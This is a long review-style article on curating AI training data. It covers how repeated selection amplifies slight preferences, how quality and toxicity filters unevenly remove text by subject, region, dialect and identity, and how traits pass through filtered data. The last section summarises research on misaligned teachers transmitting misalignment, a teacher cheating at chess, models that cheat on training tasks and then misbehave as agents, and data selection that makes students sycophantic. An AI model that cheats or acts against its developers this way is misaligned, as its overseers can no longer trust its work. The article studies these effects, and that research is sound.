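Suppose a model uses two writing styles equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. In a direct comparison, people would pick the favoured style 52.5 per cent of the time, a preference few curators would notice. After 10 rounds of selection, the ratio of the favoured style to the other is e¹, or 2.7 to 1. After 30 rounds it is e³, or about 20 to 1, and the favoured style makes up 95 per cent of the output.

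| Favoured style's share of direct comparisons | Reward difference | Rounds to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 75 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 30 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 8 |

The ratio grows more slowly when there are fewer outputs to choose from. With a reward difference of 0.1, the ratio after 30 rounds is between 9 and 10 to 1 for four outputs and about 4.5 to 1 for two.

### Preference tuning without a reward model

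Developers produce the same shift deliberately with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

In RLHF, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, p₀. The optimal model gives each output x a probability proportional to p₀(x)e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward. Repeated selection gives probabilities proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)), so t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t.

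In RLHF, someone chooses β and can stop the model from moving too far. With repeated selection, the penalty weakens every round without anyone deciding that it should. The equivalence also means that a single RLHF run with β = 1/30 would, in theory, turn the same slight preference into the 20 to 1 ratio that took 30 rounds in the example.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that in each round the average of e^r rises by at least

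((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward among the outputs the first model can produce. The average keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward, so the process can end only when the variance of the reward is zero. At that point, only outputs with the highest reward are left. If several kinds of output tie for first place, they keep their original proportions, so variety that people are indifferent to can survive. But anything people like even slightly less eventually disappears.

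### Choosing confident images

The most relevant experiment for curators who can't judge content used a reward that seemed neutral. Ferbach and colleagues started with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and the team kept 2,500 and trained the generator on them. The reward was a separate classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class that was.

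The mix of classes became more and more uneven, even though the reward wasn't designed to favor any class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so selecting the images it was confident about also favored those classes. Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, went up, so curators who inspected images one by one would have seen an improvement.

When two thirds of the training data in each round were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off.

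### How much real data is enough

Real data limits the effect because it puts back some of what selection removes. If a tenth of each round's data is real, every kind of output keeps at least a tenth of its share in the real data, however much people dislike it.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula for where the mix settles when preferences are fixed and K is large:

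p(x) = (1 − η) p_real(x) × Z / (Z − η e^r(x))

Here η is the synthetic share of the data and Z is the average of e^r once the mix has settled. The table applies this to the two styles, assuming they are equally common in the real data.

| Real data in each round | Favoured style's final share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 95% |
| None | 100% |

So a moderate amount of real data nearly cancels a slight preference, while a token amount does little.

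The formal guarantees cover only much smaller shares of synthetic data. Ferbach and colleagues can bound the model's distance from the real data only if the synthetic share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs to choose from. For a choice among four, that limit is 25 per cent. In their experiment, which kept one image in 20, training stayed stable with a third of the data synthetic.

### What judges reward when they can't judge content

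A consistent preference for correct answers would grow in the same way, which is why selection can improve a model. But if judges can't tell which answers are correct, correctness earns no reward, and only features they can see gain ground. Suppose a model's answers start out like this:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong | 30% | 10% |

Judges who can't assess correctness give confident answers 0.1 more reward than hedged ones. After 30 rounds of selection, accuracy has fallen from 60 to 42 per cent, though no judge favoured answers for being wrong. If the confident answers had been correct more often than the hedged ones, accuracy would have risen.

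People often choose between answers they judge equally truthful. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. They called 72.4 per cent of the pairs a tie on truthfulness but only 13.8 per cent a tie on overall quality, so in most pairs something other than truthfulness decided the winner. Many of the truthfulness ties were probably between two sound answers, since the team favoured questions that don't need expertise.

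Model judges have stronger surface preferences than people do. Ten of the 12 judges tested chose the longer answer more often than people did. In nine of 12 pairings with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers. Developers who filter a model's output with a model from the same family may therefore amplify the family's habits. Asking a judge for reasons offers little protection, because the judges could write reasons that fitted even verdicts people disagreed with.

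*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured individual features by editing answers. It reports that reward models' preference for vague or jargon-filled answers differed from people's by more than 50 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for structured formatting. Length and flattery also produced substantial gaps.

People's own preferences can be slight. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that preference data uniformly trains models to flatter. But repeated selection can amplify even a slight preference if it is consistent.

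According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF greatly enlarges a slight skew towards longer answers already in the data. Correcting for length alone can make training amplify other features instead, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. This may be because, under the formula, the next strongest preference still grows every round once length earns no reward.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI found a preference of this kind in its own models. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. This happened because a reward signal meant to favour good answers from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality also favoured creature metaphors.

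ChatGPT's Nerdy personality wrote 2.5 per cent of responses but accounted for 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the reward that encouraged the habit and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its goblin mentions rose again, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

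Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, but curators would have much more trouble finding and filtering out an unearned tone of certainty, because no keyword identifies it.

### Judges with the wrong preferences

Some of the people choosing may not share the curators' goals. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They prove that the outcome depends on the covariance between the exponentials of the genuine users' rewards and the paid users' rewards. The average reward for genuine users still rises if this covariance is positive, but can fall if it is negative. The same calculation applies to honest judges who reward the wrong features.

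In their CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users gave airplanes a reward of 10 and each later class one point less than the one before. Reversing 20 per cent of the comparisons, chosen to do the most damage, lowered the average reward after one round from 6.36 to between 5.47 and 5.65. An equal mix of classes would score 5.5, so this removed nearly all the benefit of selection. After more rounds of one such attack, the model mostly produced the classes that users liked least. Reversing comparisons at random did less harm, although the results varied a lot between runs.

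Real data was only a partial defence. It pulled the mix of classes back towards the real photographs, but not towards what users wanted.

### Judges who see only part of the picture

Honest judges can also reduce the variety of a model's output if their reference examples are too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that can compare synthetic data only with their own records. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round keeps only the outputs closest to a local ideal, variety shrinks towards zero. This happens even when all the old data stays in the collection, which would otherwise largely prevent model collapse.

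They tested this by training image generators for ten rounds and selecting a quarter of the new images each round. The selection methods used a reference set with a skewed mix of classes. The scores below measure distance from real images, so lower is better.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 96 |
| Closest to cluster centres | 102 | 87 |
| Closest to the reference average | 116 | 87 |
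| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 92 |
| Best method combining ten organisations' references | 71 | 69 |

On CIFAR-10, two of the three standard methods did worse than random selection. On faces, all three beat random selection, probably because even a skewed set of faces shows what a face looks like. When the local reference sets had a representative mix of classes, selection helped on CIFAR-10 too. Curators with a narrow reference set might therefore do better to select at random.

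### Bias can grow without a judge

Some amplification happens even without selection. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then had the model rewrite each biography from its first 30 tokens, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds.

The team measured how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women. Their index of this gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because the team measured it on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable.

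Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.84 while MMLU accuracy barely changed. By the fifth round, however, accuracy had dropped from 42 to 32 per cent. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and fell to 13.45 by round five, when the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. A small gap can therefore also mean that a model has lost general ability.

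The team's sampling setting may have contributed, because it makes likely words slightly more likely and so mildly selects for typical writing.

### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula assumes the reward never changes. If the reward changes, the differences from each round add up, so a preference of 0.1 in one round cancels a preference of −0.1 in the next. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) builds on this by alternating between two conflicting rewards to preserve variety. But when K is large, alternating has the same effect as adding the two rewards, so in the long run only outputs that tie for the highest total survive.

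Preferences can also drift towards whatever people see most. Wei and colleagues prove that, with such drift and no real data, any kind of output with a large enough head start can take over permanently. In their experiment, airplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent of images in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats. With 90 per cent real data, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases. The experiment is weak evidence about slight preferences, though, because by the formula the initial preference for airplanes was strong enough to bring them to about 94 per cent in a single round. Preferences also moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output each round, so their drift had little influence on the result.

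A second assumption is that each model can reproduce any distribution exactly. Selection could then never produce anything the first model couldn't, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Real models generalise, so they may combine what they learned from good examples into something new. They also generalise bad habits, as when the goblins spread beyond the personality that had earned the reward. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out too varied and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the right level.

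Finally, outside data helps only if it lacks the preference that selection amplifies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators favour text to which language models assign high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If writers share this taste and use AI to polish their work, new human text will reflect it too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific passages with a language model's revisions and, on average, found the revisions clearer and more exciting. But they preferred the original for a substantial share of the passages, and some readers disagreed sharply. That disagreement slows the growth of any one style, as long as curators don't replace the readers with a single judge.

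## Whose writing and which subjects filters keep

A filter can favour some people's writing in a single pass, before repeated selection amplifies the effect. Several teams have measured this by running filters on text for which they had information about the authors or subjects, then comparing what the filters kept with what they removed.

### From reference set to preference

OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's quality filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched 968 of the schools with census and education data.

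School newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local home values, each 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees, or each 14-point fall in the percentage of rural residents. Each effect is modest, but by the fitted formula, a school in an area with four times the home values, 40 points more graduates and 60 points fewer rural residents would score about 8.5 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which a simple link between wealth and scores wouldn't predict.

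Subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The reference set probably explains these preferences. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of the websites supply 75 per cent of the documents, and the most common sites include British and American news outlets, sports sites and technology news. Student articles about national affairs, written in a reporter's impersonal style, resemble this material, and Gururangan and colleagues expected to find more of them at schools with more resources.

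The scores did not track other standards of quality. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about the same as articles from reliable ones. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. Scores on 12,100 English-exam essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the question a candidate answered predicted the score much better than the mark did. Essays about advertising scored higher than essays about travelling in groups, which tend to describe personal experience.

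In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested more filters on a wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' occupations, interests and locations from those pages, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. The table covers four classifiers that differ only in their reference sets. For an unbiased classifier, every figure would be about 10 per cent.

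| Reference set | Kept most often when only the top 10% stays | Removed most often when the bottom 10% goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | News sites 27%, correspondents 38% | Sites about homes 21%, home inspectors 33% |
| Reddit links | News sites 32%, game developers 43% | Real estate 20%, home inspectors 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News sites 28%, correspondents 32% | Blogs 21%, quilters 25% |
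| Wikipedia | Research and universities 26%, laureates 35% | Cleaning services 22%, wedding planners 21% |

The classifiers seem to respond to the vocabulary of a job. Among occupations that a classifier already favoured, pages with more job-specific words scored even higher, but among the lowest-scoring occupations such words made no difference or lowered the score further. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower. Individuals scored higher than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors.

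Filters without a reference set also remove some kinds of pages more often than others. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model check features such as length, repetition and common words like "the". They removed 47 per cent of pages from fashion sites but 19 per cent from legal ones, and 42 per cent of jewellery designers' pages but 16 per cent of counsellors'. Many shop pages consist of product names and specifications, and probably relied on pictures that text extraction leaves out.

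Educational filters more obviously favour some subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Science was among the highest-scoring areas, as expected from a classifier that predicts ratings of educational value. But filtering at the usual thresholds of 3 or 4 leaves some subjects clearly over-represented, which is a problem for developers whose users need other subjects.

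### Region, language and dialect

Most English corpora also go through a language filter, which can remove English pages. Lucy and colleagues found that one such filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Subject explains part of the gap, since 29 per cent of the Eastern Asian sites were in a group about equipment and product quality, which lost 13 per cent of its pages. If the filter had removed the region's other pages at the average rate of about 5 per cent, the region would have lost about 7 per cent of its pages, roughly one and a half times the average. Subject alone therefore probably can't account for the gap, and Asian pages still had the lowest scores after a statistical adjustment for subject and length.

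The team found two other causes. Language filters misclassify English text that contains unfamiliar names of people, places and products. Many pages really are multilingual, such as those with an English text next to its Chinese translation, and a filter that gives the whole page one score can reject both texts.

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, is the closest equivalent of a quality filter for images. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied it to 12.8 million image–caption pairs and kept the best-matching 30 per cent. In a sample, 48 per cent of pairs with English captions passed, a higher share than for any other common language. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it is less able to match captions in other languages. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, perhaps because accurate descriptions help them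 sell pictures.

Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Face-recognition software found 42 per cent more images of men than of women before filtering and 64 per cent more afterwards. But not every gap favoured the majority. When the team grouped faces by race with a second method, images in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can trace these differences to particular examples. The differences may also partly reflect which websites have good captions.

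Dialect is harder to audit because someone has to detect it first. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English. Their detector labelled about 0.03 per cent of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of the share. They also compared how 16 filters scored web pages in this variety and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans, and 13 scored the African American Language pages lower on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets.

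This evidence is weaker than it looks. The filter comparison used texts that the detector rated at least 80 per cent likely to be in the dialect. Native speakers checked texts in that range from another corpus and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a filter ought to remove. The team also tested texts from known sources, and most filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, which may explain the shortage of natural speech in these corpora more than filtering does.

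A standard of quality that works in English can also fail in another language. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that filtering German text with a classifier trained on translations of DCLM's examples improved the resulting model, while using a classifier based on FineWeb-Edu's idea of textbook quality was no better than not filtering. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two Arabic classifiers that were highly accurate on a sample of web text but identified none of the high-quality pages. If nearly all pages are bad, a classifier can be accurate by rejecting everything, so curators who don't read the language could easily mistake a useless filter for a good one.

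### Filters for harmful text

Developers often add separate filters for hateful or sexual content. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on samples of web text that each mentioned about 128,000 people. A list of sexual words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the occupation removed most often among Western women, although it was not among their five most common occupations overall. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches for a list of hateful terms.

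Two of the seven filters were quality classifiers, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The one trained on OpenWebText removed 45 per cent of mentions of Western men and 33 per cent of mentions of Western women. Both classifiers also kept most of the apparently toxic text. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85 per cent of all sentences but at least 90 per cent of those that the harm filters had flagged. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of flagged ones. The classifiers presumably kept flagged sentences at a higher rate because encyclopedias and newspapers also cover crime, sex and slavery.

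Some developers nevertheless rely on quality filters to remove harmful text. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open multilingual models, explains that the developers did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because they considered its educational filter selective enough. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test educational classifiers, so this assumption may be reasonable, but their results are a good reason to check it.

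Pretraining filters can flag harmless sentences. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students review 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters had flagged. One of these sentences described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The percentage would probably be lower for flagged text in general, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed.

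The same audit reports that, among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the sexual word list flagged 77 per cent of those with transgender terms and 48.5 per cent of those with cisgender terms. These rates show which filter catches such sentences, but they do not measure how often the filters remove them from the web as a whole.

### Unequal removal, worse service and wrongful removal

Showing that filters remove some people's text more often does not establish that models serve those people worse, or that the filters were wrong to remove the text. Each of those conclusions needs separate evidence.

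There is strong evidence that filters remove text unequally by subject, occupation and region. The samples are large, and the same patterns appear with several filters. The evidence is weaker for dialect and identity terms, because the detectors are unreliable and the samples are harder to interpret.

There is very little direct evidence that unequal removal makes models serve people worse. None of these audits involved training a model. Gururangan and colleagues say they can't make claims about GPT-3's behaviour without access to its data and filter, and Hong and colleagues argue that harm is likely without testing it. Models do perform worse in some dialects, but this could also be due to later training or to how little text the web contains in those dialects. To separate these causes, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the removed pages restored, and test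 both on the language of the people concerned. The nearest result is from an experiment by Longpre and colleagues, cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity. That experiment tested an ability rather than how well models serve a particular group.

Whether the removal was wrong depends on what the filter is for. A filter that rates unreliable news as highly as reliable news measures truth poorly, but its makers wanted useful training text, and a model can learn grammar even from false articles. Removing equal shares of pages from every region isn't automatically right, since a region with more spam should lose more pages. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would rather not have their work in a training set. The two students who reviewed flagged sentences wanted to remove some advertisements for sex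 work because the ads objectified women, and to keep other, very similar ones because sex workers might otherwise become invisible.

### The case for filtering, and what the remedies cost

Developers filter training data because it improves results on the tests they use. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) notes that FineWeb-Edu's makers reported gains over unfiltered data on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which mostly contain exam-style questions. Gururangan and colleagues criticize the GPT-3 filter but agree that some selection is inevitable because nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write. An unfiltered crawl also over-represents whoever publishes most online.

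The weak point in this defence is that the tests often leave out the same things as the filters. Deas and colleagues consider language-understanding benchmarks unlikely to contain African American Language. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of FineWeb and its multilingual successor, found text for every combination of region and cultural topic it examined, though the amounts varied more than 100-fold. It found no benchmark for 21 per cent of these combinations. If a filter removed most of the text on a combination without a benchmark, the benchmark average would not fall.

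The easiest remedy is for developers to publish how often each filter flags text about different groups, as Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues propose. This wouldn't change the training data, but it would let other people find the problems. Current practice is moving away from such disclosure, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, who reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones mostly describe their filters in general terms. Another easy change would be to identify language paragraph by paragraph, which could keep the English half of a bilingual page.

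Curators can also use several reference sets, but the result depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose two classifiers decide independently, and each keeps 50 per cent of one group's good pages and 30 per cent of another's. If a page has to pass both, 25 and 9 per cent remain, so the first group's advantage grows from 1.7 to 2.8 times. If passing either is enough, 75 and 51 per cent remain, and the advantage shrinks to about 1.5 times. However, accepting pages that pass either classifier also lets in more bad pages.

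Quotas deal with the inequality by keeping the best pages within each subject or region instead of applying one threshold to all pages. Olmo 3's developers already rank pages within topics. None of the audits measured how much a quota by region or dialect would reduce a model's ability. The closest figure comes from the experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues, in which aiming selection at a wider range of tests lowered scores on the ten standard tests by 1.5 points.

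A quota also needs reliable labels. With the current dialect detector, a quota for African American Language would bring in many lists of musicians' names. Even texts that do contain dialect features need sorting, because native speakers thought that non-native speakers, companies or machines had written about half of those in one filtered corpus. Consulting the community helps, but doesn't produce a single standard. The three native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues mostly agreed on whether a text contained the dialect. They agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a language model should produce such text, and no more often than chance on whether the text reinforced a stereotype.

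## Behavioural traits that pass through content filters

Curators can inspect every item in a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model with a habit they would have rejected. The habit may not appear anywhere in the training data, so better readers or stricter content filters might not have caught it.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a copy that had not been fine-tuned. Traits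 also passed through computer code and worked mathematics solutions. When the teacher was broadly misaligned, meaning that it tended to act against its developers' intentions, the student became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers had encoded the preference in a way that any sufficiently capable model could learn, the Qwen student should have learned it too.

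Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary prose. Their teacher paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and a second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no animal-related keywords. A student trained on the paraphrases of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The team then had the teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins, and the student's preference still rose by 18.1 points. The results for eagles were similar, but the effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

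### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one sufficiently small gradient step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, provided the two models start from the same parameters.

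Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Someone makes a teacher from this model by raising b by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student that starts from the original model trains only on the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent raises a and b by 0.05 each, because both affect the number output equally. The student now matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has acquired half of the teacher's added liking for owls.

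In a different model, the number output might be a − b. Raising that output by 0.1 would increase a by 0.05 and lower b by 0.05, so this student's preference for owls would weaken slightly.

The general argument is short if the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let Δ be the small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J be the table of how each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so a gradient step with learning rate η moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

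ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's. Different training prompts change J but can't make it negative. However, the result covers only one small step, and a model can move towards another's parameters without acquiring a particular behaviour.

### Where the effect appears

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student of a neutral teacher. Some preferences moved the wrong way, and students of elephant-loving teachers named elephants less often. The team also trained a simple classifier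 to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from neutral ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. A more powerful classifier might do better, but people reading the lists would have little to go on.

The effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. These experiments mostly use LoRA, which trains small added tables of parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect grew and then shrank as the added tables got larger, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9 per cent without it.

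The disagreement about LoRA isn't settled. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a July 2026 post whose title says the effect happens at every table size, given enough data and the right learning rate.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain which traits get through. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations:

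v = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral one

Adding this vector v to the activations of an untouched model can make it behave as if it had received the instruction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in much the same direction. The team tested 16 animals, and the student didn't acquire a preference for the four whose vectors had no effect on Qwen's stated preference. The vectors also help explain why preferences fail to transfer between different models. A model's own vectors generally helped it predict the numbers it had written under the instruction, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

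Useful skills can pass in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary instructions and removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved at letter counting from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained only on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. A curator grading the answers or the numbers would not have noticed the skill or the cheating.

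### Selection alone can create a preference

In all these cases, a model with the trait wrote the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, instead used lists of uniformly random numbers. They used influence scores to estimate how training on each number would change a small Llama model's stated favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but skipped the 27 per cent of numbers estimated to reduce elephant answers the most. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17 to 80 per cent. Skipping numbers at random left the share close to 17 per cent, and skipping the numbers estimated to increase elephant answers the most brought it close to zero.

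This result is preliminary, and Long and Paulo aren't sure why it works. But it means a selection rule can give a model a preference that wasn't in the candidate data. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random settings. A rule chosen for some other purpose would have this effect only if its choices happened to correlate with a trait across many examples, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

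Selecting ordinary text can also pass on behavioural traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000 in a public preference dataset. A small model scored each pair by how much a prompt describing a trait increased the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training on the selected pairs made student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs did. Unlike the effect of number lists, this effect carried over to different student models. People who publish or select data could exploit such effects.

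A biased judge may also be enough to transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs still acquired a judge model's hidden trait through the judge's scores. The study did not detect the effect when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a different problem, because the training examples do have a visible fault. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. A programmer could have spotted the holes, but would probably have expected the model to learn only to write insecure code.

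*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which nearly identical code was presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The new framing removed the implication that the writer meant harm.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic later found the same effect in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Standard safety training made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. Training them on documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad character removed the misalignment.

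These results suggest that the examples change what kind of character the model plays. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this. It identifies a few directions in a model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and that bad examples from four unrelated subjects have in common. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad examples produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made misalignment worse, so curators can't assume that faulty examples scattered across many sources will do less harm than the same total in one source.

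The directions may form long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still change the behaviour of the finished model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations from before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. Curators who look only at the fine-tuning data would therefore miss part of the cause of the model's behaviour.

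Even so, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested. It also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability.

### Removing knowledge that curators can name

Content filters work much better when the unwanted thing is a body of facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone cause serious harm. Their filter had two stages:

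1. A keyword list checked every document. Documents with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training set, which was the case for about 92 per cent of the pretraining text.
2. A classifier read the rest and removed documents it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team had trained it partly on examples labelled by experts.

The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list had flagged.

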